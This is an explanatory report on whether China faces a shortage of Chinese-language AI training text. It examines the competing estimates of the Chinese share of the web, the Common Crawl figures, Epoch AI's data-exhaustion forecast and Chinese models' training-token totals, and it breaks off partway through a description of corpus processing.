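# China's shortage of Chinese-language AI training data and its 2028 dataset plan

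## What was reported in August 2026?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, learn from enormous amounts of text. The text, images and other material a model learns from are called its training data, and most of the text in the best-known collections is English. Analysts and Chinese researchers have complained for years that good Chinese text is hard to find. In June 2026 the Chinese government published a plan to build datasets for AI by the end of 2028. In August the press linked the plan to this complaint and reported that China was running out of Chinese text to train on.

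The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried the story in early August. On 8 August the technology news site The Next Web relayed it under the title *China’s new AI bottleneck isn’t chips* (2026). The main claims are these:

- Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, against nearly half for English.
- Large platforms, such as the messaging app WeChat and the video app Douyin, do not share their data with outside developers.
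- Publishers are starting to forbid the use of their books for AI training.
- Chinese developers pay more than Western ones for each useful token (a token is the unit in which a model reads text).
- The government plans to have national AI datasets ready by 2028.

The Next Web also draws a conclusion from all this: the data shortage explains part of the gap between Chinese and American models.

The title's "isn't chips" is questionable, because chips are still a pressing limit on Chinese developers. In December VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) described a new American rule on overseas data centres that could push the next model from Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, into 2027. Any shortage of text would add to that constraint.

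### Where the claims come from

The August story is a news report based on a web survey, a forecast and the views of a few named people, not on a new study. The survey comes from W3Techs, a company that counts websites by language, so the 1.3% is a share of websites, not words. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, forecasts that the world's supply of good public text will run out within about six years. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has also warned of a "data wall" by the end of the decade. Neither the forecast nor Karpathy's warning is specifically about Chinese.

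Yu Xiaohui, president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated research institute, argues that countries now compete over the supply of good data as well as over models and computing power. Sun Maosong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and an editor of the *Proceedings of the 24th China National Conference on Computational Linguistics (CCL 2025)*, wants the authorities to digitise archives, old manuscripts, scientific literature and dialects. The National Data Administration (NDA), the Chinese government agency in charge of data policy, drew up the plan. Liu Liehong heads the agency, according to the Fujian provincial government (2026).

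Yu's remark about competition also appears in a New York Times analysis from the same month, Pierson and Wang's *China wants to shape what the World’s AI knows*. The analysis traces the remark to an article Yu published in July on the NDA's own website, so he is not quite a detached observer. The Next Web names no source for the claims about platforms and the cost of a useful token.

Most of the story also predated August 2026. Language Log's *Vignettes of quality data impoverishment in the world of PRC AI*, a post on a linguistics blog, quotes a Financial Times report from February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, in which analysts blamed a lack of good Chinese text for Chinese companies' trouble catching up. An earlier chatbot from the search company Baidu reportedly could not answer when Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, was born. Wang and Zhi (2024), in *推动 AI 高质量数据集建设 促进数据资源开发利用*,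 an article from a Chinese institute for research on the information industry, gave the same 1.3% figure for Chinese and 59.8% for English. Lin (2025), in *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, described China's training data as too small, low in quality and scattered, and blamed commercial habits, regulation and the poor use of public data.

By the summer of 2026 the subject had also become political. On 5 July Guangming Daily, a Communist Party newspaper, gave a full page to Chinese-language data for AI. Chen (2026), *Why data may become China’s most durable advantage in the AI race*, reported this in the South China Morning Post three weeks before the August story. In that article, analysts called language data a "more winnable" arena for China than chips, while granting that scarcity and quality were still problems. The South China Morning Post therefore presented Chinese-language data as a possible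 strength in July and as a bottleneck in August. The two articles give opposite impressions but do not strictly contradict each other, since a country can be short of data and still well placed to produce it.

Pierson and Wang instead report that China has plenty of data, from state surveillance and from the hundreds of millions of people on its platforms, but that the separate departments and companies holding it do not pool it. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told them that removing the domestic obstacles to the flow of data is China's top priority. Their explanation concerns access to data, and would hold even if half of the web were in Chinese.

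### How a model learns from text

Text has to become numbers before a model can use it. A program known as a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which Yang (2026), in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, describes as the small units of text that AI models read and process. Take the sentence 我喜欢喝茶。 ("I like drinking tea."), which has five characters and a full stop. A tokenizer might cut it into four tokens:

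我 (I) | 喜欢 (like) | 喝茶 (drink tea) | 。

The tokenizer then swaps each token for its number in a fixed list, and the model works with the numbers.

That list determines where the cuts fall. Developers usually build it by finding the character sequences that appear most often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, few Chinese words make the list, so the tokenizer has to split the sentence into single characters or even fragments of characters, and the same sentence takes six tokens or more. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, reported that Chinese text needs 11% to 64% more tokens than English on the American Claude and GPT models, but fewer tokens than English on the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. As a rule of thumb, a token in a Chinese model is one or two characters. According to the World Economic Forum (2024), when ByteDance, the owner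 of Douyin, launched its Doubao model in 2024, it equated 2 million characters with 1.25 million tokens, which works out to 1.6 characters per token.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token. Given 我, the model should give a high probability to something like 喜欢, and given 我喜欢, perhaps to 喝茶. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in the list, and the training program computes a penalty, usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave 喝茶 a probability of 2%, the penalty is about 3.9. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. If the probability later rises to 20%, the penalty falls to about 1.6.

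Repeating this procedure over trillions of tokens produces a system that can write. The model learns grammar and facts from the text, rather than having them entered separately, to the extent that they help with prediction, so it usually doesn't learn facts that are missing from the text. A further stage, post-training, refines how the model handles particular tasks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that data generated by other models is more immediately useful in post-training. The August story is mainly about pretraining, where the volume of data matters most.

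The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its first language model on about 2 trillion tokens of Chinese and English, and its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens in many languages. At ByteDance's rate for converting characters to tokens, a Chinese book of 200,000 characters is 125,000 tokens, so 14.8 trillion tokens would equal about 118 million such books.

(Tokens also measure how much people use AI, which invites confusion. Officials announced in April 2026 that China's daily token use had reached 140 trillion, as the Fujian provincial government reported. That number counts the text that models handle for their users. It is no guide to how much text there is to learn from.)

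### Corpora and Common Crawl

A corpus is a large collection of text assembled for training or research. In July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026) launched AoCang, a specialised and carefully edited corpus of research papers, patents, scientific books and data in a form that AI systems can use.

Common Crawl is a free archive of web pages from which many training corpora are built. HotAir's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms* (2025) describes it as petabytes of data from billions of pages (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Wang and Zhi call it the most popular dataset, and Cowhig (2026), in *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*, notes that the mix of languages in such sources affects how well a model performs. The Chinese share of Common Crawl is a different statistic from the W3Techs figure of 1.3%, although articles on the subject often give the two side by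 side.

Developers don't train on the raw archive, because it contains menus, advertisements, spam and many copies of the same page. For its first model, DeepSeek removed duplicates, filtered out poor text and then gave more weight to less common kinds of material in what was left. A developer may discard most of a crawl this way, so the size of a crawl is a poor guide to the size of the final corpus.

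### Why amount and quality both matter

The argument that the amount of training text matters is the easier one to make. Training text has to include a word or fact in many contexts before a model can predict it reliably, and a language with less text provides fewer of them. Fortune (2025) reported that models write well in English but perform significantly worse in other languages. Pierson and Wang recall a 2023 test in which researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology questioned ChatGPT in Chinese, and it described the basketball player Yao Ming as the first Chinese woman to play professionally in the United States. OpenAI has updated ChatGPT many times since, so the example illustrates the concern but may not describe current models.

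More text helps little if the text is bad, because the procedure above rewards a model for predicting errors as much as for predicting truths. The Chinese news site Huanqiu describes ordinary data as mostly unreviewed web text, prone to factual mistakes and muddled concepts, and high-quality data as fact-checked, reviewed by experts and traceable to a source. As an example, it cites Lin Hui, who directs a laboratory for medical decision-making in Zhejiang province. He complains that some of the public medical material online is careless, contradictory or out of date, and that models trained on it give worse answers. Zhejiang now has a medical database in which experts have reviewed every entry.

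Data quality probably also explains the claim that Chinese developers pay more per "useful" token. The Next Web gives no figure for the difference and says only that there is less native-language material to work with. The reason may be that more Chinese text has to be discarded. To use invented proportions, if two in ten English tokens pass the filter but only one in ten Chinese tokens does, and collecting and checking a token costs the same in either language, each useful Chinese token costs twice as much. Or the reason may be labour. Huanqiu reports that labelling Chinese data used to cost 1.8 to 2.5 times as much as labelling English data, because Chinese is more ambiguous and depends more on context, though better technology has since made the work easier. The tokenizer is a less likely cause, since CGTN reports that Chinese models need fewer tokens for Chinese than for English.

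### Two claims to keep apart

The August story contains two claims, and either could be true without the other.

One claim is that Chinese text is scarce. This could mean that little of it exists, that developers cannot reach or lawfully use much of it, or that most of what they can use is poor. At most, the 1.3% figure bears on how much exists, the silence of WeChat and Douyin on what developers can reach, and the publishers' notices on what they may use. Whether scarcity does any harm is a separate question. A model that has learned chemistry from English text may be able to answer chemistry questions in Chinese. If so, missing Chinese textbooks would matter less than their number suggests.

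The other claim, made by The Next Web, is that the 2028 plan is Beijing's response to the shortage. The plan is about industry datasets, which each serve one sector of the economy, such as health care or manufacturing. The official summary in People's Posts and Telecommunications News, *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026), covers their supply, circulation and use. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated the April draft as *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026). The draft's introduction does describe data as a growing bottleneck for Chinese AI, but particularly data for systems that interact with the physical world, such as robots. Pierson and Wang report that the plan also calls on China to share its datasets with the rest of the world.

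Factory sensor readings may be badly needed to train robots, but they contain hardly any Chinese prose. Whether the plan relieves a shortage of Chinese text therefore depends on what the datasets contain and whether language model developers can access them.

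## What does the figure of 1.3% measure?

The 1.3% is a share of websites, and W3Techs counts everything under one domain name as one website, so a four-page site counts the same as all of Baidu. Even as a share of websites, the figure is probably too low, but it is hard to tell by how much because the best-known rival estimates, which range from 10% to 20%, also have serious faults.

### How W3Techs counts

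W3Techs publishes surveys of web technology: which sites run on which server software, which use which programming language, and so on. Content language is one more item on the list, and the company handles it in much the same way as the others. Going by W3Techs' *Technologies Overview* and W3Techs' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Choose the sites. W3Techs keeps those it considers relevant, judging by their content and by the links between sites. It drops empty sites, near-duplicates, spam, parked domains (addresses that someone has registered but does not use) and addresses that redirect elsewhere.
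2. Merge the subdomains. All the blogs that live under WordPress's own domain make one website.
3. Visit each site about once a month, in most cases reading a few sample pages beyond the home page.
4. Decide which language the site uses.
5. Divide the number of sites in each language by the number of all sites whose language the company knows.

Deciding which language a site uses is the hard part. A web page's code can include a label naming its language ("zh" for Chinese, "en" for English), but readers don't see the label, and the page works just as well if it is wrong. On the W3Techs forum, a user, Nooben (2016), in *How the languages are detected?*, pointed to a site that W3Techs listed as English although its only label was Russian. Sam Soltano, a W3Techs administrator, replied that the program looks at the page's code, the headers a server sends with the page and samples of the text.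 At that time it also used data from partners such as Alexa, Amazon's web traffic service, which has since closed. Soltano wrote that these sources quite often contradict each other, and that the program then applies further rules, for instance about common mistakes in language codes. He also told another user, Mr Pete (2019), in *What standard(s), what sense of ability to disambiguate?*, that sites' own statements about their language are "often quite unreliable". At least in 2019, then, W3Techs did not rely on the label alone. It has not published the rules it uses to settle a conflict.

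Sources disagree about the size of the survey's sample. The survey's most persistent critic is Daniel Pimienta of the Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet (OBDILCI), a civil society organisation that has worked on the subject since the 1990s. Pimienta (2022), in *Resource*, described the sample as the 10 million most visited sites according to Alexa. OBDILCI's *English@Web* later described it as the one million sites on Tranco, a public ranking of popular sites. HostingAdvice's *Straight to the Facts* mentions both lists, which may explain the difference.

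W3Techs itself gives no exact number, only "many millions". It uses a customised Tranco list, together with data from Google's Chrome browser, for the reports that sort sites by popularity. One of those reports rules out the smaller number. In W3Techs' *Usage of content languages broken down by ranking* (2026), English has 49.5% of all sites in the survey but 47.3% of the top million. If the sample were the top million, the two percentages would be the same. Ten million was about right in 2019, when Soltano spoke of the "top 10 million", and the sample may still be that size. (The same comparison weakens one of Pimienta's objections, that extrapolating from the top million to the whole web favours English. In this survey the top million is slightly less English than the rest.)

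### Why sites and pages give different answers

The Chinese share of the web depends on whether you count sites or pages. Suppose the web had only 100 sites. Ninety-nine are English-language sites for small businesses, with 100 pages each, and one is a Chinese-language discussion forum with a million pages. This web would be 1% Chinese by site and 99% Chinese by page (1,000,000 out of 1,009,900).

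Neither figure is a share of text. If a forum page holds a tenth as much text as a business page, the Chinese share of the text is about 91%.

The example is extreme, but the Chinese web has sites like that forum. The supplementary data to Pimienta's *The method behind the unprecedented production of indicators* lists Tieba, a collection of forums owned by Baidu, with 300 million subscribers. Tieba is on a subdomain of Baidu's main site, so under the subdomain rule the two count as one site, and Tieba's discussions add nothing to the count.

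### The figure over time

The 1.3% in the August 2026 reports was up to date, and the figure was also 1.3% in January 2022 and January 2024. The table combines W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) with the company's quarterly series (2025) and monthly series (2026).

| Date | Chinese | English | German | Persian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
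| January 2015 | 2.8% | 55.6% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| January 2018 | 2.1% | 51.2% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| January 2022 | 1.3% | 63.6% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| October 2022 | 1.7% | 61.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| January 2024 | 1.3% | 52.2% | 4.7% | 1.5% |
| August 2025 | 1.1% | 49.2% | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| August 2026 | 1.3% | 49.5% | 5.9% | 0.9% |

Most of the fall in the Chinese share came before 2022, before ChatGPT and the rush for training data. In the twelve months before the press reported that Chinese text was running out, the share rose, though because of rounding the rise could be as small as a tenth of a percentage point. A share can also fall while the number of Chinese sites grows, if other languages grow faster, so the fall is not evidence that Chinese text is running out.

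The figures for other languages are a reason to distrust the whole series. German fell from 6.0% to 2.0% and then climbed back to 5.9%, but most German-language websites surely did not go offline and return three years later. In January 2022 the survey had more than two and a half times as many Persian sites as Chinese ones, and by August 2026 it had fewer Persian sites than Chinese ones. Swings like these look like the result of changes in the sample or the detection program. English fell most sharply, from 61.1% to 57.7%, between October 2022 and January 2023, and W3Techs stopped using Alexa's rankings in November 2022. The timing may be a coincidence, since the company says it used Alexa only for its reports on popularity, and English had begun to fall earlier in the year. Either way, a change of 0.2 points in the Chinese figure means very little.

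### Pimienta's criticism

Pimienta's main complaint is about sites in more than one language. In his view W3Techs gives each site a single language, and English is the default wherever a site has an English version. OBDILCI's *W3Techs Multilingualism Bias* works through an imaginary web of five sites:

- one with 10 English pages
- one with 10 Spanish pages
- one with 2 French pages
- one with 5 English and 5 French pages
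- one with 10 pages in each of the three languages

English has 25 of the 62 pages, or 40%. If each site is counted under one language, with English as the default, English gets three of the five sites, or 60%. The five sites have eight language versions, an average of 1.6 per site. Dividing 60% by 1.6 gives 37.5%, which is the English share of language versions and close to its share of pages. Pimienta proposes this division as a correction for W3Techs' English figure.

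The method does not work for Chinese. If Pimienta describes it correctly, the 1.3% figure covers only Chinese sites with no English version, and a Shanghai manufacturer with a site in both languages counts as English. Correcting the figure would require knowing how many such bilingual sites there are.

Pimienta seems to be right that W3Techs now counts nearly every site under just one language. The languages that W3Techs lists for August 2026 add up to 99.6%, and the total would be well above 100% if sites were credited with all their languages. When OBDILCI counted every language version on a million popular sites, the shares of sites added up to 341%. Soltano implied in 2010, however, that W3Techs could count a site under more than one language. A forum user, Andrea (2010), in *Rankings*, had noticed that almost every language had a higher share among the top 1,000 sites than overall, and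 Soltano explained that many top sites, such as Facebook and Wikipedia, support several languages. Pimienta's claim that the one language counted is always English is still an assumption, although a likely one for many international sites.

Pimienta has a second explanation for the low Chinese figure in particular. OBDILCI's *Comparison Between Different Approaches to Measure Proportion of Languages on Line* reports that when his group checked sites by hand, half of the Chinese sites in its sample were labelled as English. This is probably because page templates often come with "en" already filled in and nobody changes it. If W3Techs relied on the label to save computing time, as he suspects, it would miss those sites.

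This error may well matter, but it has a rough upper limit. W3Techs' *Distribution of content languages among websites that use China as server location* (2026) classes 66.8% of the sites hosted in China as Chinese and 32.8% as English. The English share looks high, even allowing for exporters who write for foreign customers. If every one of those "English" sites were really Chinese, the count of Chinese sites hosted in China would rise by about half. The same correction applied to Chinese sites everywhere would raise 1.3% to 1.9%. Even if W3Techs had missed half of all Chinese sites, the true figure would be 2.6%, still far below 10%.

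Pimienta's remaining argument is that 1.3% is implausibly low. He estimates that about 17.4% of people online speak Chinese. If only 1.3% of content were in Chinese, the language's share of content would be 0.08 times its share of users, and he has hardly ever found that ratio below 0.5 for any language. OBDILCI calls the result "nonsense". It is odd, but the argument assumes that internet users everywhere produce web pages in their own language at broadly similar rates. That assumption is most doubtful in China, where so much writing happens inside apps.

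### The rival estimates

Three other estimates are widely quoted. Dataprovider, a data analysis company, reports in *What languages does the web speak?* that roughly 10% of websites are in Chinese. Netsweeper, which sells web filters, puts the share at 19.8%, and OBDILCI's model gives about 19%. OBDILCI has also built a crawler, a program that visits sites and records what it finds, but the crawler's result is very different from the model's.

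| Source | Date | What it counts | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W3Techs | August 2026 | Sites, in practice one language each | 1.3% | 49.5% |
| Dataprovider | January 2023 | Sites, main language only | about 10% | 51% |
| Netsweeper, as reported by OBDILCI | June 2023 | Web pages | 19.8% | 26.3% |
| OBDILCI's model | April 2026 | Nothing directly; an estimate | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| OBDILCI's crawler | June 2026 | Language versions of popular sites | 2.9% | 20.1% |

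Dataprovider is the most useful comparison because, like W3Techs, it counts sites and in effect gives each one a single language. The two roughly agree about English for January 2023 (51% against 57.7%), but W3Techs had Chinese at 1.6% that month and Dataprovider had it at about 10%. Multilingual sites cannot explain this sixfold gap, because neither survey counts more than one language per site. By the estimate above, wrong labels explain only a little of it.

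The remaining difference is the choice of sites. Dataprovider told OBDILCI that it ran a language detector over 99 million sites, far more than W3Techs appears to use. Many of the extra Chinese sites could be small, little visited, or the kind of throwaway site that W3Techs deliberately removes. A developer would discard much of that too. But W3Techs also appears to miss much of the mainland Chinese web. In its *Distribution of web hosting providers among websites that use Chinese* (2026), the most common host is Wix, an Israeli website builder, with 17.6%, followed by Alibaba with 10.8% and Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese company, with 7.6%. Chinese hosts would probably dominate a representative sample of the Chinese web. Dataprovider's 2023 count covered only 62 countries, which could inflate the Chinese share.

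Netsweeper's figure of 19.8% would be the best of these estimates if it could be checked. The company claims it examined 12 billion web pages, and counting by page avoids the problem of multilingual sites. But it has not disclosed how it chose the pages or identified their language. A filtering company might, for example, see mostly the pages its customers request. Pimienta's group used the company's contact form twice and wrote to a senior executive in March 2024, but got no reply. Netsweeper's figure is close to Pimienta's, but without the method, that could be a coincidence.

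Pimienta's own figure of 19% comes from a model. The model starts with the number of speakers of each language in each country and the percentage of people there who are online, which gives each language's share of internet users. It then computes four more shares, for the use of online services, for traffic, for the languages that apps and translation programs support, and for how digitally developed the speakers' countries are. It averages the five shares to estimate each language's share of web content. In the 2022 version, Chinese speakers made up 18.5% of the people online, and the estimated share of content in Chinese was 21.6%. Pimienta puts the margin of error at plus or minus 20% of each estimate.

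Pimienta's model estimates web content without examining any web pages. If every Chinese speaker stopped writing on the open web and moved to WeChat, the number of speakers online would stay the same, and so would most of the estimate. The estimate might even rise, because the model also counts subscribers to services including WeChat (1,225 million), Douyin (600 million), QQ (595 million) and Weibo. Pimienta thus uses the popularity of apps as evidence of web content, when the apps are one of the main reasons to think that the open web has little Chinese content. This may do little harm for most languages, but it makes the model nearly useless for estimating what a crawler could collect in Chinese.

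OBDILCI's crawler provides a test of the model, which the model fails for Chinese. The crawler takes random samples from Tranco's list of a million popular sites and records every language version it can find. OBDILCI's *Main Project 2* reports that in June 2026, 67.5% of the sites had an English version and 9.9% had a Chinese one. The observatory puts the Chinese share of web pages on these sites at 2.9%. This is in effect a share of language versions, since the sites had 3.4 versions on average and 9.9 divided by 3.4 is 2.9. A huge site's Chinese version therefore counts the same as a tiny site's. The crawler also failed to process 46.9% of the sites, some because they no longer worked and others because they blocked it.

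OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) compares the model with an earlier run of the crawler. The two nearly match for English, at 20.1% and 21.8%, but for Chinese the model gives 19.0% and the crawler 2.8%. OBDILCI's *1st MECILDI runs 4/2026* (2026) treats the English result as confirmation of the observatory's predictions and attributes the Chinese result to the list of sites. It argues that the model deserves more trust because Tranco's sources are mostly Western, so the Chinese sites on the list are probably those that Chinese speakers abroad visit. This criticism of the list is sound and agrees with what W3Techs found about hosting, but a biased list only leaves the 19% figure untested and gives no reason to believe it.

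Dataprovider's 10% is the best available count by site, though it is nearly four years old. The W3Techs figure is very likely too low. Of the two estimates near 20%, one uses an undisclosed method and the other uses a model that cannot distinguish websites from apps.

### The Chinese share of Common Crawl

The Chinese share of pages in Common Crawl is a more direct measure of the text available for training models, because many developers start from that dataset. It is usually about 4.8%, more than three and a half times the W3Techs figure, and can vary slightly from one crawl to the next.

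Common Crawl runs each HTML page (ordinary web pages, not PDFs or images) through Compact Language Detector 2, a program that recognises 160 languages. It can list up to three languages for each page, and the statistics use the first. This deals with several of the faults above. A forum with a million archived pages counts a million times. If the Shanghai manufacturer has 50 pages in Chinese and 50 in English, and the crawler collects them all, each language gets 50. A few English buttons on a Chinese page should not cause it to be counted as English.

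The archive is still not a representative sample of Chinese writing. Common Crawl concedes that its data has "always been biased towards English content". It also warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented, because its crawler avoids overloading servers and obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers should not visit. This is a serious gap in China, where the biggest platforms hold so much of the text. The crawler also can't read posts inside closed apps, and it would miss any mainland site that blocks foreign visitors. All of this lowers the measured Chinese share, so 4.8% probably underestimates how much of the web is Chinese.

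These gaps matter less, however, when the figure is used to describe training data, because a developer who builds a corpus from Common Crawl doesn't have the missing pages either. The figure describes less well the data held by companies like Baidu, which have their own crawlers, or by anyone who buys books or news archives. It is also a share of pages before filtering, so the share of tokens used to train a model may be quite different.

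A percentage also doesn't show how big the archive is. The index of the April 2026 crawl alone has 2.19 billion rows, according to *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*, one for each page the crawler fetched. If 4.8% of those pages are in Chinese, that crawl contains about 105 million Chinese pages.

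## How much Chinese text is there to train on?

The open web probably holds several trillion tokens of good Chinese text, much more than anyone can download ready for training. One of the larger open Chinese collections has 0.42 trillion tokens. Leading Chinese developers train on more than 30 trillion tokens across all languages.

### How Epoch AI counted the world's text

The forecast in the August story, that good public text will run out within about six years, came from Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, put the world's usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. The full paper, which Villalobos and colleagues first posted in 2022 and later revised, gets there in four steps:

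1. Count the pages. The researchers took 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large collection of web text, and looked up how many results Google reported for each. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index has about 250 billion pages. That was their median estimate.
2. Convert pages into tokens. The average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. This gives some 440 trillion tokens, or 510 trillion once the uncertainty in each number enters the calculation.
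3. Throw out the bad text. From earlier filtering experiments, they judged that between 10% and 40% of web text is worth keeping after the removal of duplicates.
4. Allow for repetition. A model can learn from the same text several times, though it gains less each time. They treated this as equivalent to having two to five times as much text.

For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens leaves 102 trillion, and counting those three times gives 306 trillion. The 300 trillion therefore includes repeats, and dividing it by two to five leaves 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct good text. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024), a technology blog post, separately estimated 60 to 160 trillion tokens of high-quality web text.

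The estimate leaves out text on closed platforms and in private messages, which the paper puts at roughly a quadrillion tokens each. Developers are unlikely to use much of that text because it is private, often low in quality, and divided among rival companies.

The forecast compares this stock with the growth of training datasets. The largest had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. Villalobos and his co-authors combined this trend with a second projection in which computing power limits growth, and got a median date of 2028 with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The "six years" in the August story is therefore the late end of the range. Many developers train smaller models on extra text because smaller models cost less to run, and heavy use of this method would bring the date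 forward.

"Running out" here means that a single training run would use all the text. Developers can reuse that text for the next model, but they can't add much more.

Epoch AI's original 2022 forecast, *Will we run out of ML data*, wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out around 2024. It assumed that books, papers and similar edited material made up about half of all high-quality text, which limited the total to about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that training on carefully filtered web pages could work better than training on edited collections, and that repeating data did little harm, so Epoch AI raised its estimate.

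The 2024 estimate is still in use. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, still gives a stock of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens and says the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030. Epoch AI doesn't expect data as a whole to run out by then, because developers can turn to images, video and model-generated text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, a May 2026 paper on the supposed shift from a shortage of computing power to a shortage of text, also relies on the 2024 work.

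### The Chinese part of it

Epoch AI gives no figure for Chinese text. Multiplying its total by the competing estimates of the Chinese share of the web gives possible figures. The table shows these in trillions of tokens, for Epoch AI's central estimate and both ends of its 90% interval.

| Chinese share | What the share measures | Of 100 trillion | Of 300 trillion | Of 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
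| 1.3% | Websites (W3Techs) | 1.3 | 3.9 | 13 |
| 4.8% | Pages in Common Crawl | 4.8 | 14 | 48 |
| 19% | OBDILCI's model | 19 | 57 | 190 |

The middle row is the most defensible because it uses a share of pages in Common Crawl. Epoch AI counted pages and took their average length from Common Crawl, so its estimate should be multiplied by a share of pages rather than a share of websites.

Apart from the doubts about the model behind it, the bottom row combines sources that disagree about how much of the web is in English. OBDILCI puts the share at about 20%, while Epoch AI worked with about 45%. If Epoch AI had the amount of English text right but English is only 20% of the web, the total is 2.25 times larger, or 675 trillion tokens, and the Chinese part is 128 trillion, not 57 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues mention this factor of 2.25 and conclude that it hardly affects their forecast.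 That is fair for the world total, but the factor more than doubles the estimate for Chinese.

*Breaking through “data bottleneck” of AI large models* (Li, Feng and Huang, 2025), a policy article in the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*, cites an estimate that there is about eight times as much English text as Chinese. That is close to the ratio in Common Crawl, which is a little over nine to one, and far below the 38 to one in the W3Techs survey.

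So 14 trillion tokens is a reasonable central figure, but it includes repeats. Without repeats, the same share gives about 3 to 7 trillion tokens of good Chinese text.

The estimate is less certain than even this range suggests. The word counts in the first step came from RefinedWeb, an English collection, so the method measures Chinese pages only indirectly. According to the paper itself, Google's index may share Common Crawl's Western bias, which would make the Chinese figure too low. The calculation also assumes, without evidence, that Chinese pages are as long as others and survive filtering as often.

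Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. At ByteDance's rate of 1.6 characters per token, and three bytes per Chinese character in the usual encoding, a token holds 4.8 bytes of Chinese, close to the 4 bytes that Epoch AI assumed. A tokenizer designed mainly for English would count more tokens in the same Chinese text. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-4's tokenizer fitted only about half as much text into each token for modern Chinese poetry as for English web pages. The problem isn't confined to Chinese. *Motif 3* (2026), which describes a Korean model, reports that the model's 12.5 trillion training tokens would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers tested.

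### What Chinese developers train on

Chinese developers publish the size of their training runs more often than American ones do. The totals below for DeepSeek's earlier models come from Li and his co-authors. Others come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). The totals for Alibaba's Qwen models come from two papers by outside researchers, *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) and *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026).

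| Model | Year | Training tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 2024 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 2024 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | about 36 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | about 15 more than K2, including images |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 |

Kimi (2026) announced a newer model, K3, in July and said a technical report would follow. Alibaba released another, Qwen3.8, in August, but by November the company had not posted a paper on it to the main preprint server, according to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026).

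Chinese developers have assembled very large training sets despite any shortage of Chinese text. Qwen3's total is more than twice the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3.

They did so by using much more than Chinese text. Qwen3's data covers 119 languages, and all of these totals include material such as computer code and mathematics. The totals don't show how much of the data is Chinese. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's tokens were Chinese. That would be 6.6 trillion, less than half of the 14 trillion estimated above. If half of them were Chinese, it would be 16.5 trillion, and the model would already have used the whole stock, repeats included. A Chinese developer could run short of Chinese text long before the world runs short of text, but only if it wanted its models to learn mostly from Chinese.

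The growth of these totals also gives a rough check on Epoch AI's forecast. DeepSeek's total grew 2.2-fold between December 2024 and the first half of 2026, whereas the trend of 2.4-fold a year would have more than tripled it. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are 12% of the 300 trillion in the stock, so even if growth returned to the old trend, a developer at that level would need about two and a half more years to use it up. Even so, the *Kimi K2* paper gives the limited supply of high-quality human data as a reason for trying to get more learning out of each token. It doesn't distinguish between Chinese and other text.

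### The open Chinese corpora

The large companies keep most of their training data private. University groups and smaller firms depend much more on published corpora, where the shortage is easier to see.

Several Chinese corpora are free to download. The public version of WuDao is 200 gigabytes, or around 40 billion tokens at the rate above. SkyPile has 150 billion tokens. WanJuan, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released in 2023, combines Chinese and English text with images and video. Adding up the sizes of such corpora would overstate how much text there is, because many draw on the same web pages.

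*OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* (Yu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes datasets made by merging several of these corpora and keeping the best text. The main one, Fineweb-edu-chinese, is modeled on an English dataset of educational web pages. Its first version has about 90 million documents and 200 billion tokens. The second has more than 180 million documents and 420 billion tokens, and about a tenth of its documents come from WanJuan.

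A web page goes through a good deal before it ends up in such a dataset:

**Extraction.** Software strips out the code, scripts and layout, leaving the plain text. According to Villalobos and colleagues, a typical web page is 10 to 20 times the size of the text on it, so only 5% to 10% of the bytes remain. The makers of the source corpora had already extracted the text and done some basic cleaning before the OpenCSG team began.

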